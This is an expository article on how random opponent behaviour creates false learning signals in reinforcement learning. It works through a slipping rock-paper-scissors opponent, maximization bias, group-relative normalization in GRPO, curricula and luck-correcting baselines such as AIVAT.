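# Training reinforcement-learning agents against increasingly noisy opponents

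## Noisy opponents and training curricula: the basic terms

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, receives a number rating the result of each action, and learns to favour actions that bring higher numbers. Games are a standard way to test the method, and most games have an opponent. If the opponent has habits, the agent can learn to exploit them. But if the opponent also plays partly at random, the agent will sometimes win with a bad move or lose with a good one, and learning from those games can mislead it. One remedy is a curriculum that starts with a predictable opponent and adds randomness in steps.

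### States, actions and returns

The *state* is the situation the agent faces at a given moment, which in chess is roughly the position on the board. The agent takes an *action*, receives a *reward* (a number that can be zero or negative), and moves to a new state. It chooses actions according to its *policy*, which gives the probability of each action in each state. A problem with this structure is called a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" means that the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and action.

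The agent's goal is a high *return*, the total reward it collects in an episode, such as one complete game. Many algorithms count later rewards for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, in which a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. In a game of known length, γ can be 1.

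V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy. Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The difference, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is the *advantage* of the action. A positive advantage means that taking the action first has a higher expected return than following the policy from the start.

The agent never observes these averages directly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts dynamic programming, which computes a policy from known transition probabilities, with reinforcement learning, which has only sampled transitions. The "advantage" inside a running algorithm is therefore usually an estimate of how much better an action or a whole game turned out than some baseline expectation, and luck affects that estimate.

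### A fixed opponent is part of the environment

An opponent whose policy never changes needs no separate place in this model. Suppose the agent plays a in state s while the opponent plays b with probability μ(b | s), and the rules of the game then lead to state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a, b). For the agent, the chance of reaching s′ is

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b μ(b | s) T(s′ | s, a, b)

where the sum runs over every move b open to the opponent. The agent's expected reward is an average of the same kind. The opponent's choices enter the odds exactly as a roll of dice would.

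Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, states this as an exact result for any number of fixed opponents. The optimal policy of the resulting decision process is a *best response*, the policy that earns the most reward on average against those particular opponents. The opponents may have memory, as long as it is finite and included in the state. If the agent cannot see what an opponent remembers, it faces a harder problem with hidden information.

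If the opponent learns, the outcome probabilities change while the agent is still estimating them, so the usual convergence guarantees no longer hold. A curriculum that changes the opponent also changes these probabilities, but if it does so in steps, the agent faces an ordinary fixed problem between steps.

### The running example: a cycling opponent that slips

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work through by hand. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, made a test out of the repeated game, with 1,000 rounds to an episode and 43 scripted opponents from competitions of the early 2000s. Two of the simplest mark the ends of a scale. RotateBot plays rock, paper, scissors in that order, over and over. RandBot picks every move uniformly at random. (Scripted opponents remain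 in use. *From Player to Master* (2026) trains language-model agents on rock-paper-scissors opponents that follow fixed sequences, react to the last move or run longer counter-patterns.)

The running example falls between those two. The opponent intends to cycle through rock, paper and scissors, but in each round it instead plays a uniformly random move with probability ε, the *slip rate*. Most of the literature uses ε for the learner's own rate of random exploration, but here it describes the opponent. The agent gets +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. Slips do not change the cycle, so the opponent intends paper after intending rock, whatever it actually played. The agent sees the last intended move, so it always knows which move the opponent intends next.

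A uniformly random move matches the due move one time in three, so at slip rate ε the opponent plays the due move with probability 1 − 2ε/3 and each of the other two with probability ε/3. If rock is due, paper wins with probability 1 − 2ε/3 and loses to scissors with probability ε/3, for an average of 1 − ε per round. Rock averages 0, and scissors averages −(1 − ε). At every slip rate below 1, the best response is therefore the move that beats the due move.

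| Slip rate ε | Best response wins | ties | loses | Average reward per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.1 |
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0 |

The example is easier for the agent than most games are. A slip affects one reward but not the next state, whereas a slip in chess would change the position on the board. The agent in the example also sees the opponent's intended moves. In the benchmark's default setting, an agent sees only the moves that both sides actually made in the last round. Against an opponent that cycles through moves and sometimes slips, such an agent would lose its place in the cycle whenever a slip produced the wrong move, and it would face the hidden-memory problem again.

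### Two ways to learn from a result

A Q-learning agent keeps an estimate of Q for every pair of state and action, and corrects one estimate after each move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The arrow means that the right-hand side replaces the old estimate. The agent took action a in state s, received reward r and arrived in state s′. The maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′, and γ is the discount factor. The term in square brackets is the difference between what the agent just experienced and what it expected. The learning rate η, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that difference added to the old estimate.

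A policy-gradient method adjusts the policy itself. The policy has numerical parameters θ (the weights, if it is a neural network), and after each episode the agent changes them all at once:

θ ← θ + η Σₜ γᵗ (Gₜ − b(sₜ)) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ)

Here π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) is the probability that the policy assigned to the action it took at step t. The gradient, ∇ log π, is the direction of change in θ that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. Gₜ is the return from step t onwards, b(sₜ) is a baseline, Σₜ sums over the steps of the episode, and η and γ are as before. The usual baseline is an estimate of V(sₜ), which makes the term in round brackets an estimate of the advantage. The update makes the action more likely when this term is positive and less likely when it is negative.

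Suppose the opponent is due to play rock, every Q estimate is 0, and η = 0.1. The agent correctly plays paper, but the opponent slips and throws scissors, so the reward is −1. The estimate for paper drops to −0.1, below both wrong moves. Neither formula has a term for the opponent's intention, so a loss caused by the opponent's slip has the same effect as one caused by the agent's own mistake.

*Reinforcement Learning* explains that Q-learning with a lookup table provably converges to the right values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate decays properly. The proof still holds if the opponent is noisy, as long as its behavior is fixed. Noise therefore causes trouble only when training is finite or when the agent uses a neural network, to which the lookup-table guarantee does not extend.

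### Four things that go by the name of noise

*Opponent noise* is the randomness in an opponent's moves that carries no information about the opponent's strategy. A *regularity* is a dependence of the opponent's moves on the state or the history that an agent can predict and exploit. *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (2025) describes the fixed policies of the other players as "stationary noise". That usage is too broad here because it includes the regularities the agent is trying to learn.

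An opponent can play randomly and still follow a pattern. SwitchBot, another of the 43 scripted players, never repeats its last move and chooses between the other two at random with equal probability. After SwitchBot plays rock, its next move must be paper or scissors, so an agent that plays scissors in that round will win half the time and tie the other half.

The slip in the running example is the simplest kind of opponent noise. The opponent slips at a fixed rate, and each slip replaces its intended move with one drawn uniformly at random. A *softmax* opponent instead picks each action with probability proportional to exp(value/τ), where value is its own estimate of the action's worth and τ is its *temperature*. When τ is near zero, it almost always plays the action it values most, and when τ is very high, it plays almost uniformly. If it values three actions at 1, 0 and −1, then at τ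 = 1 it chooses them with probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. An opponent that intends the best action and slips at ε = 0.5 chooses them with probabilities of about 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17. Both choose the best action about equally often, but the softmax opponent chooses the worst one only about half as often. Its errors also carry information about its values, so they are not noise in the strict sense.

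*Observation noise* corrupts what the agent sees but does not change how the opponent plays. In the running example, the agent would sometimes misread which move is due. It could then throw the wrong reply even if it had learned the right one for every due move.

All three of these are usually random, whereas an *adversarial disturbance* is chosen to hurt the agent. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) sorts robustness research by what the disturbance affects (observations, dynamics, actions or rewards) and, separately, by how adversarial it is. These two properties are independent. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of more than sixty tasks, offers both random and adversarial disturbances to observations, actions and environments, and in one version a language model chooses the disturbance. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning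 via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the adversarial model closest to the slip, in which a polluted action replaces the agent's own with a fixed probability.

A cycling opponent with a hostile slip sees the agent's choice with probability ε and plays the move that beats it. The agent's best response is still to beat the next move in the cycle, but its expected score per round is now 1 − 2ε instead of 1 − ε, and becomes negative once ε exceeds one half.

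An opponent's hostility can also change which action is best. Garrido-Merchán has an agent choose between an action that succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9 and another that succeeds with probability 0.7. An agent that uses the midpoint, 0.75, takes the first. An agent that expects an adversary to set the probability assumes 0.6 and takes the second, and more data about average outcomes will not remove this difference. Results on adversarial training therefore need further argument before they can be applied to opponents that make random mistakes.

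### What noise changes

Raising the opponent's slip rate affects training in two ways at once. First, each round gives weaker evidence about which action is good. At ε = 0.6, the right move fails to win four times in ten, so the agent needs many more rounds to tell it from the wrong ones.

Noise also changes how strong the opponent is. The best response wins a full point per round against a noiseless cycler but only a tenth of a point at ε = 0.9, so noise protects this opponent. A skilled opponent, however, would lose games through its random moves. Lanctot and colleagues found that, among their learning agents that chose moves by softmax, higher temperatures made the agents somewhat less exploitable. *StratFormer* (2026), which trains an agent for games with hidden information, deliberately uses the link between noise and strength. It generates training opponents using a deviation weight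 between 0 and 1, measures how exploitable each one is, which is more careful than inferring this from the weight, and keeps 50 evenly spaced by exploitability.

Because of the second effect, a low score against a noisy opponent doesn't necessarily mean that the agent has learned poorly. An agent that averages 0.4 a round has learned everything there is to learn if ε = 0.6, but has missed a good deal if ε = 0.

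### Curricula and noise schedules

A *curriculum* is a planned or automatic ordering of training conditions, usually from easier to harder. Wang, Chen and Zhu (2020), in *A Survey on Curriculum Learning*, divide it into a difficulty measure and a training scheduler. For reinforcement learning, *Curriculum Learning with a Progression Function* (2020) defines a curriculum as a sequence of tasks, each a Markov decision process, meant to help the agent learn a final task. A fixed opponent is part of the transition probabilities and rewards, so each slip rate gives its own decision process. Under this definition, a sequence of slip rates is therefore a curriculum.

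A *noise schedule* sets how noisy the opponent is at each point in training. For example, ε might be 0 for the first thousand episodes, 0.3 for the next thousand, and 0.6 after that. The schedule can also be constant. An agent trained with ε at 0 throughout is *clean-trained*, and one trained with ε fixed at the level used in the final test is *noise-trained*.

A curriculum can advance on a fixed schedule or according to results. *Learning Tennis Strategy Through Curriculum-Based Dueling Double Deep Q-Networks* (2025) raised the opponent's skill on a fixed schedule, from 0.40 for the first 400 episodes to 0.44, 0.47 and finally 0.50. Prediction error spiked briefly at each change, but the agent won about 99% of its matches in every phase, so the increases can hardly have challenged it. *StratFormer* uses results, switching from learning to model its opponents to learning to exploit them once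 its prediction error has stayed below a threshold for three checks in a row, or after 3,000 epochs at the latest. In automatic curriculum learning, a program sets the schedule and fits the training situations to what the agent can currently do. Romac's *(Automatic) Curriculum Learning for RL* introduces the approach for beginners.

Any such ordering relies on transfer, meaning that what the agent learns at one stage must be useful at the next. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020), a survey of the field, therefore treats moving between tasks as a transfer-learning problem. In the running example, transfer is perfect because the policy that is best at ε = 0 is still best at 0.9. Perfect transfer is not guaranteed in a game where slips create new opportunities or make an old trick too risky.

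## How an opponent's randomness becomes a false learning signal

In the running example, the opponent's slips don't change the best replies at any slip rate below 1, but they can change what the agent learns. The unlucky loss pushed the agent's estimate for paper below its estimates for both wrong moves. That update was a *false learning signal*, an update that credits or blames an action for an outcome caused by chance.

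Over enough games, the errors above and below a move's true average cancel. An agent can still reach wrong conclusions, partly because training stops before the errors fully cancel, and partly because learning algorithms transform noisy estimates in ways that do not preserve averages. Suppose two moves have equal value, and the estimate for each is independently off by +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. Each estimate has an average error of zero, but the higher of the two is off by +0.1 in three cases out of four, so its average error is +0.05. Dividing by a measure of spread, or choosing the next action from an early estimate, can cause similar errors.

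### Too few games to tell two moves apart

Suppose the opponent is due to play rock. The agent has to detect that paper, the best reply, earns 1 − ε more on average than rock, which ties. How many games this takes depends on the variance of the rewards (their average squared distance from the mean), which is 1 − ε/3 − (1 − ε)² for paper and 2ε/3 for rock. If the agent tries each move n times, the standard error, or typical chance error, in the difference between its two averages is √((sum of the two variances)/n).

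A common standard of evidence is a gap of two standard errors. At that point the worse move comes out ahead only about 2% of the time. The number of games needed is

n = 4 × (variance of paper + variance of rock) / (1 − ε)²

| Slip rate ε | Gap | Variance, best move | Variance, tying move | Games needed per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.4 | 26 |
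| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.6 | 516 |

The number of games required grows a hundredfold from the first row to the last, mostly because the gap shrinks. The square of the gap falls by a factor of 49, while the summed variance only doubles. At ε = 0.9, an agent that stopped after 26 games per move would rank the two moves wrongly about a third of the time. With three due moves and three replies to each, 516 games per pair comes to about 4,600 rounds.

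The number of games needed varies just as much in richer games. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) had ten language models play five classic games against one another, with 300 games per pairing. In Cournot Duopoly, where two firms choose how much to produce, 20 games were enough to put 95% of the pairs of models in the same order as the full set. The models behaved very differently in that game. Colonel Blotto, where players divide a budget among battlefields, took 200 games because the models all spread their budgets about evenly and scored nearly alike. These models were already trained, but an agent comparing two of its own policies by their results faces the same statistical problem.

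### The direction of a single update

A policy-gradient agent starts updating before it has played 516 games, and the simplest version updates after every round. Suppose it plays the three moves with equal probability, has a separate parameter for each, and faces an opponent that is due to play rock. The update helps if paper wins or scissors loses, and does harm if paper loses or scissors wins. In other rounds, the update does not favor either of these two moves over the other. At ε = 0.3, 53% of updates help and 7% do harm. At ε = 0.6 the figures are 40% and 13%, and at ε = 0.9 they are 27% and 20%, or about three harmful updates for every four helpful ones.

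*SPEED-RL* (2025) measures how useful such updates are by the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio, which is essentially the squared length of the true gradient divided by the variance of its estimates. When this ratio is close to zero, a single update brings almost no expected improvement. For the agent just described, the ratio is (1 − ε)² / [2 − (1 − ε)²]. It equals 1 against a noiseless opponent and falls to 0.32, 0.09 and 0.005 at the three slip rates in the table.

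Each additional player adds randomness. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) argues that the chance of a gradient step in the right direction falls exponentially with the number of agents. In its example, N agents each choose 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the reward is 1 if all the choices match and 0 otherwise. The agents estimate the gradient from a single round without subtracting a baseline. According to the paper's proposition, the estimate then points the right way with a probability proportional to (0.5)ᴺ, which is about one in a thousand for ten agents.

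The proof supports a weaker claim. It replaces the stated reward with one given only when every agent chooses 1. This change is necessary because under the stated reward, agreeing on 0 is as good as agreeing on 1, so the true gradient at the starting point is zero. With the new reward, all N agents choose 1 in a fraction (0.5)ᴺ of rounds, and each of those rounds produces a correct step. In every other round the reward is 0 and the agents do not change. Correct steps therefore become rarer as N grows, but the agents never take a wrong one. The result also depends on the agents not subtracting a baseline. If they subtracted the average reward, slightly more than half of all steps would point the right way for any odd N, though most of them would be tiny.

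The falling signal-to-noise ratio is the sounder part of the argument. Lowe and colleagues divide the gradient's mean by its standard deviation, which gives 0.58 for two agents and 0.03 for ten. Their example involves teammates who must coordinate, so it applies only loosely to a fixed opponent that slips. In the running example, the slips cause wrong updates.

In language-model training, gradients are noisy even without an opponent, because the model samples its own answers. *GradAlign* (2026) estimated how closely the gradients of different problems agree in a math model with 1.5 billion parameters, then repeated each estimate with a new random seed. The correlation between the two sets of estimates was only 0.30 with 32 sampled answers per problem, 0.49 with 128, and 0.79 with 512. Sampling more answers is an inefficient way to reduce this noise. When *SALT* (2026) raised the number of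 attempts per task from 2 to 256, the amount of independent gradient information did not grow in proportion, because many attempts pushed the model in overlapping or opposite directions.

### The highest estimate is usually a lucky one

When ε is 1, the opponent plays entirely at random and every reply is worth exactly 0. After ten games with each reply, the agent's three averages scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.26, and the highest of them is, on average, about 0.22 above the true value. This excess is called *maximization bias*. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of games, so reducing it to 0.02 takes about 1,000 games per reply.

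The bias enters Q-learning through the term γ max Q(s′, a′) in its update. The maximum over noisy estimates is too high on average, and the update passes the excess back to the preceding state, and it can then reach earlier ones. This does little harm in the running example because the agent's move doesn't affect which move is due next, so the excess raises the estimates for all three replies equally.

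This bias matters more when the agent's action decides which state comes next. Suppose the agent can take a sure reward of 0.1 or enter a round against the random opponent. Entering is worth 0, but after ten games per reply the agent's estimate of its value averages 0.22, so the agent will usually enter. The bias makes the agent favor situations with noisier rewards and with more actions to choose from.

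The standard correction is *double Q-learning*. The agent keeps two tables of estimates, A and B, and flips a coin after each move to decide which one to update. If the coin picks A, the update is

A(s, a) ← A(s, a) + η [ r + γ B(s′, a\*) − A(s, a) ]

where a\* is the action with the highest estimate in table A for state s′. An update to B swaps the two tables. Luck may have put a\* at the top of table A, but B learned from different moves and does not share that luck. Against the random opponent, B's estimate for a\* averages 0, which is correct.

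With this correction, each table learns from only half the data, and the values can come out too low. This happens when A picks an action that is not the best and B supplies that action's lower value. The tennis agent described earlier, whose opponent improved on a fixed schedule, used a double deep Q-network, which applies the same idea to neural networks.

### A constant learning rate keeps part of the noise

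If the agent gave all its past results equal weight, the error in its averages would shrink toward zero. Many agents instead use a constant learning rate η so they can follow an opponent that changes, as it does in a curriculum. Each update then replaces a fixed fraction of the old estimate with the newest result, so the estimate keeps fluctuating.

The remaining error is easy to calculate if each round counts by itself (γ = 0). Let σ² be the variance of the reward and v the long-run variance of the estimate. In the long run, an update leaves v unchanged, so

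v = (1 − η)² v + η² σ², which gives v = ησ² / (2 − η)

A plain average over (2 − η)/η games has the same variance as the agent's estimate. An agent with a learning rate of η = 0.1 is therefore only as accurate as an average over 19 games, even if it has played thousands. With η = 0.01, the equivalent is 199 games.

Learning rates of η = 0.1 and η = 0.01 both effectively average over far fewer than the 516 games needed at ε = 0.9. Assuming normally distributed errors, an agent with η = 0.1 ranks the best move below the tying move about 35% of the time, and one with η = 0.01 does so about 11% of the time. To meet the two-standard-error criterion, η would have to be about 0.004, whereas at ε = 0.3 it could be as high as 0.33. A rate that worked well against a predictable opponent can thus be far too high once the noise rises. However, a very low rate is slow to correct outdated estimates. At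 η = 0.004, an outdated estimate still has half its error after about 170 more games with that move.

### Scoring attempts against their group

Many language models now learn by group-relative training, most prominently Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and uses the result as the advantage of every action in that attempt.

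Suppose eight attempts play equally well against a noisy opponent and one gets a lucky win. The winner's reward is 1 and the others' are 0, so the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the winner an advantage of +2.65 and the others −0.38, so training reinforces whatever the lucky attempt did. Without the division, the advantages would be +0.875 and −0.125. The division also discards the size of the difference between rewards. If the lucky attempt had earned only 0.01 more than the rest, its advantage would still be +2.65. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two attempts per group, only the sign of the difference is left.

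Such groups can be very common. In the running example at ε = 0.3, eight attempts that all choose the right reply have a 0.8⁸, or 17%, chance of all winning. In the other 83% of groups, the algorithm ranks eight identical choices against each other.

Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, counted these groups in an actual training run. A model of 2 billion parameters learned to handle customer requests in a simulated back office, and the grader wrongly failed one correct result in ten. Among the groups in which all eight attempts were correct, 55.8% still showed differences in reward, close to the 57.0% that theory predicts. If the grader fails one of eight correct attempts, that attempt gets an advantage of −2.47 and the others get +0.35. (These figures differ slightly from 2.65 and 0.38 because Sakib uses the sample standard deviation.)

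In another part of the experiment, the grader was accurate but the agent's tools failed at random. To measure the effect of luck, Sakib ran the same policy eight times under each of eight random fault schedules. The schedules explained 33 to 38% of the variance in reward at the start of training and 44 to 53% after 100 steps. A likely reason is that the agent made fewer mistakes of its own while the faults stayed just as frequent.

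These false signals did little damage with the unreliable grader. Agents trained with it solved 88.0% of the test tasks, against 89.9% for agents trained with an accurate one. The study covers one model in one simulated environment, with three training runs for the unreliable grader and two for the accurate one, so the two-point difference is uncertain. The unreliable grader never passed a failed attempt, and its errors were independent of how an attempt had succeeded, so they can largely cancel over thousands of groups.

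Dividing by the standard deviation can also cause an error that more data will not remove. Suppose the agent must state the probability that the opponent will play the due move, which is 0.8 at ε = 0.3. Its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so stating the true probability earns the most on average. In the same round, a guess of 0.9 scores 0.25 more than a guess of 0.7 if the opponent plays the due move and 1.10 less otherwise, which makes it worse by about 0.02 on average. But after normalization in a group of two, only the order of the scores matters. The guess of 0.9 scores higher in 80% of rounds, so its average advantage is +0.6, and training pushes the agent toward overconfidence.

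Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this effect in experiments. They first trained a minimal model to predict random yes-or-no outcomes. After training with GRPO, it gave the lowest or highest probability available, 0.01 or 0.99, for every kind of question. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, was 0.239, against 0.002 without the division. When they trained Qwen3-4B, a language model, to predict the results of gene-perturbation experiments, the error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. The share of correct yes-or-no predictions barely changed in either case, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. It would hurt an agent that weighs a risky move against a safe one, but not an agent that only has to beat the opponent's most likely move.

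The direction and size of the bias depend on the task. *AlphaBet* (2026) leaves out the division to avoid this bias when training forecasting agents. It shows that the bias can also flatten a forecast or shift probability from one answer to another. On GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions, *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* found no distinguishable effect with groups of two and a slight loss with groups of four.

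Comparing attempts within a group can also be misleading if they face different amounts of noise. Suppose half the attempts meet a noiseless cycler and the other half meet one with ε = 0.9. If every attempt plays the right reply, the first half averages 1 and the second half 0.1. Measured against the common mean of 0.55, the second half looks like bad play. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, deliberately mix clean and noisy attempts at the same task, but avoid this problem by computing the mean and standard deviation separately for each kind.

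### Early luck changes what the agent tries next

Most of the calculations above assume that the agent tries every move equally often. In practice it prefers the moves that look best, so an early error also affects which evidence it collects later. An agent that overrates a bad move after lucky results plays it often and corrects the error, but one that underrates a good move after unlucky results avoids it and keeps the wrong estimate.

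Vivanti, Sohlberg-Baris and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Symmetric Reward Noising for Reinforcement Learning*, call this the "Boring Areas Trap". They gave 100 Q-learning agents a choice between two options. One gave an average reward of 1, with a standard deviation of 2.5, and the other always gave 0. The agents initially preferred the better option and had a learning rate of 0.05. All 100 eventually switched to the option with zero reward, and none switched back.

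The formula for a constant learning rate explains how this can happen. The estimate for the better option fluctuates around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.40, so sooner or later a run of bad results takes it below 0. The other option then looks better, and because its reward never varies, nothing corrects the mistake. Random exploration could have rescued the agents, but it faded as training went on. (This explanation takes each choice by itself. With the discount factor of 0.95 that the paper gives, the estimate for the zero option should shrink until the agent switches back, so the reported result seems to come from a simpler update than the printed one.)

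As a remedy, Vivanti and colleagues added random noise with an average of zero to the rewards of the steady option, and most agents then returned to the better one. In the running example, the slips already have this effect. At ε = 0.3 and η = 0.1, the estimate for the tying move has a standard deviation of 0.10, so an agent that abandoned the best move after one unlucky loss, with an estimate of −0.1, would probably return to it soon. An agent is more likely to stay trapped in a game with a safe option, such as a forced draw.

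Policy-gradient agents can drift in a similar way. If the rewards are pure noise, the average update is zero (given a suitable baseline), but nothing pulls the policy back to where it started. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained language models on rewards decided by coin tosses. In one experiment, they started sixteen runs from a version of OLMo-2 that solved 13.5% of the test problems. The best run ended at 80.0%, but the average gain was only 4.5 percentage points, so the other fifteen runs gained less than half a point on average.

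Rewards assigned by coin toss cannot teach a model which answers are right. Mao and colleagues conclude that the lucky updates strengthened abilities the model already had. As evidence, they report that when they replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem, accuracy still rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% in some runs. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Some researchers conjecture that the improvement comes from GRPO's rule for limiting large updates, which may favor behavior that is already likely, but others dispute this. Whatever the mechanism, an improvement in a single run does not prove that the rewards contained any information.

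Luck can also mislead an agent whose weights never change. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) studied language-model agents that write down lessons from one task and read them before the next. Each task offered a more reliable and a less reliable tool, and the agent had a log of how reliable each one had been. When the more reliable tool had just failed by chance, agents that read the resulting lesson chose the less reliable tool in 11.6% of the next runs, compared with 0.4% when they read an irrelevant note instead.

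### Accidental patterns in long histories

An agent that remembers more of the past can find longer patterns, but it also has more opportunities to find patterns that are not there. Suppose the opponent plays entirely at random and the agent chooses its reply according to the opponent's last three moves. There are 27 such histories and three replies to each, so 810 rounds give about ten games for every combination. As calculated above, the reply with the highest observed average for each history will then show a gain of about +0.22 points per round. The agent appears to have found 27 habits it can exploit, although the opponent has none. Against new random moves, these replies all average 0 points per round.

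Each additional move of memory triples the number of histories. With five moves there are 243, and the agent needs 7,290 rounds to get the same ten rounds per combination. If it has only 810 rounds, it will see each combination about once, and the false habits will look even more profitable. A shorter memory reduces the problem, but the agent then can't detect any real habit that depends on earlier moves.

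## Taking luck out of the comparison without changing the opponent

A curriculum reduces false learning signals by making the opponent more predictable for part of the training. A developer can also keep the opponent unchanged and make comparisons between the agent's attempts depend less on luck. The agent can play more games before each update. The training program can also subtract the effect of the opponent's random draws, or give competing attempts the same draws. The better these methods work, the less noise is left for a curriculum to reduce.

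### Larger and more balanced batches

The simplest way to reduce the noise is to average over a larger batch of games before each update, which introduces no bias. Averaging n independent updates multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by n. For an agent that plays all three moves equally often in the running example, reaching a ratio of 1 takes batches of about 3 rounds at ε = 0.3, 12 at ε = 0.6 and 199 at ε = 0.9.

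Larger batches mean fewer updates from the same number of games. They also don't remove errors that persist on average, such as the overconfidence that comes from dividing by a group's standard deviation.

Tests need large samples too. Hugging Face's *Exploring Environments Hub* (2025) describes a small language model that learned to sort names alphabetically. Its average reward rose from 0.403 over fifteen attempts before training to 0.578 over fifteen attempts after. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference was about 0.10, so the gain was less than two standard errors. A repeat with more samples confirmed the gain.

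When opponents differ in slip rate, batches also vary because some contain more noisy opponents than others. A *stratified* batch contains each level of difficulty in a fixed proportion. Suppose half the opponents are noiseless cyclers and the other half slip at ε = 0.9. The best reply earns 1 on average against the first half and 0.1 against the second. The variance of its reward is 0.55, of which 0.20 comes from the difference between the two halves. Stratification removes that 0.20, or 37% of the variance, at any batch size. The average stays unbiased if the fixed proportions match the long-run proportions under random sampling.

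### Baselines that account for the draws

The usual baseline, V(s), is an average over everything the opponent might do. After an unlucky draw, even a good action can therefore fall below it. Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments*, use a baseline that also depends on the random inputs that actually occurred:

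advantage ≈ Gₜ − b(sₜ, zₜ, zₜ₊₁, …)

Here zₜ is the random input at step t, and b is the average return from state sₜ when exactly these inputs follow. In the main example, an agent sends incoming jobs to one of two servers and tries to keep completion times short. If a burst of large jobs arrives just after a decision, the queues grow whichever server the agent chose. The baseline for that burst is also low, so subtracting it makes the effect of the decision easier to see. The training program records the inputs and uses them only afterwards, so the agent never sees future inputs when it acts.

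The baseline introduces no bias as long as the inputs do not depend on the agent's action. For a given state and input sequence, b is then the same number for every action, and its average contribution to the gradient is

Σₐ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) b = b ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = b ∇ 1 = 0

In a game like chess, the random number that decides whether the opponent slips meets this condition, but the opponent's move does not, because it is a reply to the agent's move. A baseline calculated from that reply could subtract part of the effect of the agent's action.

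Mao and colleagues illustrate the gain with a toy problem in which a walker steps forward or backward at random and wind adds a random push. They show that the new baseline lowers the variance of the gradient by an amount proportional to the variance of the wind. With a discount factor close to 1, the baseline halves the gradient's variance when the pushes are as large as the steps, and cuts it by a factor of about 100 when they are ten times as large. The remaining variance comes from the walker's own random choices.

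To estimate the baseline, the training program must replay the same inputs several times. Mao and colleagues run a group of episodes on one input sequence and use each half of the group to fit the baseline for the other half, so that no episode affects its own baseline. With two servers, the variance of the gradient was 50 times lower than with the standard baseline, and the reward in tests was 33% higher. Rewards were 25 to 33% higher in a ten-server version and a video-streaming task. In three simulated robot tasks with disturbances such as random wind, they ranged from 25% higher to three times as high. The learning algorithm was the same in each comparison, and the tests used input sequences that the agents had not seen in training.

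The new baseline helps much less in the running example. Whatever the opponent throws, one reply wins, one ties and one loses, so for an agent that plays all three equally often, the new baseline is always 0, the same as the old one. It can even make the updates noisier. Suppose rock is due, ε = 0.9, and the agent plays paper 80% of the time and the other two moves 10% each. With one parameter per move, the new baseline raises the total variance of the update from 0.23 to 0.44. When the opponent throws scissors, for example, the baseline drops to −0.7 because the agent usually loses with paper. If the agent plays rock, its win then counts as an advantage of 1.7 instead of 0.93.

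Mao and colleagues also derive a baseline that minimizes the variance, but use the simpler average in practice. The average works well in their tasks because a burst of jobs or a headwind tends to hurt all actions about equally.

### Correcting each result for luck

Poker researchers face a similar problem when they measure a program's skill. In 2015 the program Claudico lost to four professionals by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). Professionals consider that a huge margin, but even after 80,000 hands its statistical significance was borderline.

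Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, present a method that corrects each result for luck. It requires the probabilities of the chance events and, if possible, the strategy of at least one player. It also uses a value function u, which estimates how good each possible outcome of a random event is for the player under evaluation. In its simplest form, the correction for one event is

corrected result = result − u(what happened) + Σ_b P(b) u(b)

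where P(b) is the probability of outcome b. A good card has an above-average u, so the correction lowers the result. On average, u(what happened) equals the sum, so the correction averages zero and the estimate stays unbiased even if u is poor. AIVAT treats the random choices of a player with a known strategy in the same way. It also averages over all the private cards that this player could have held in the same situation.

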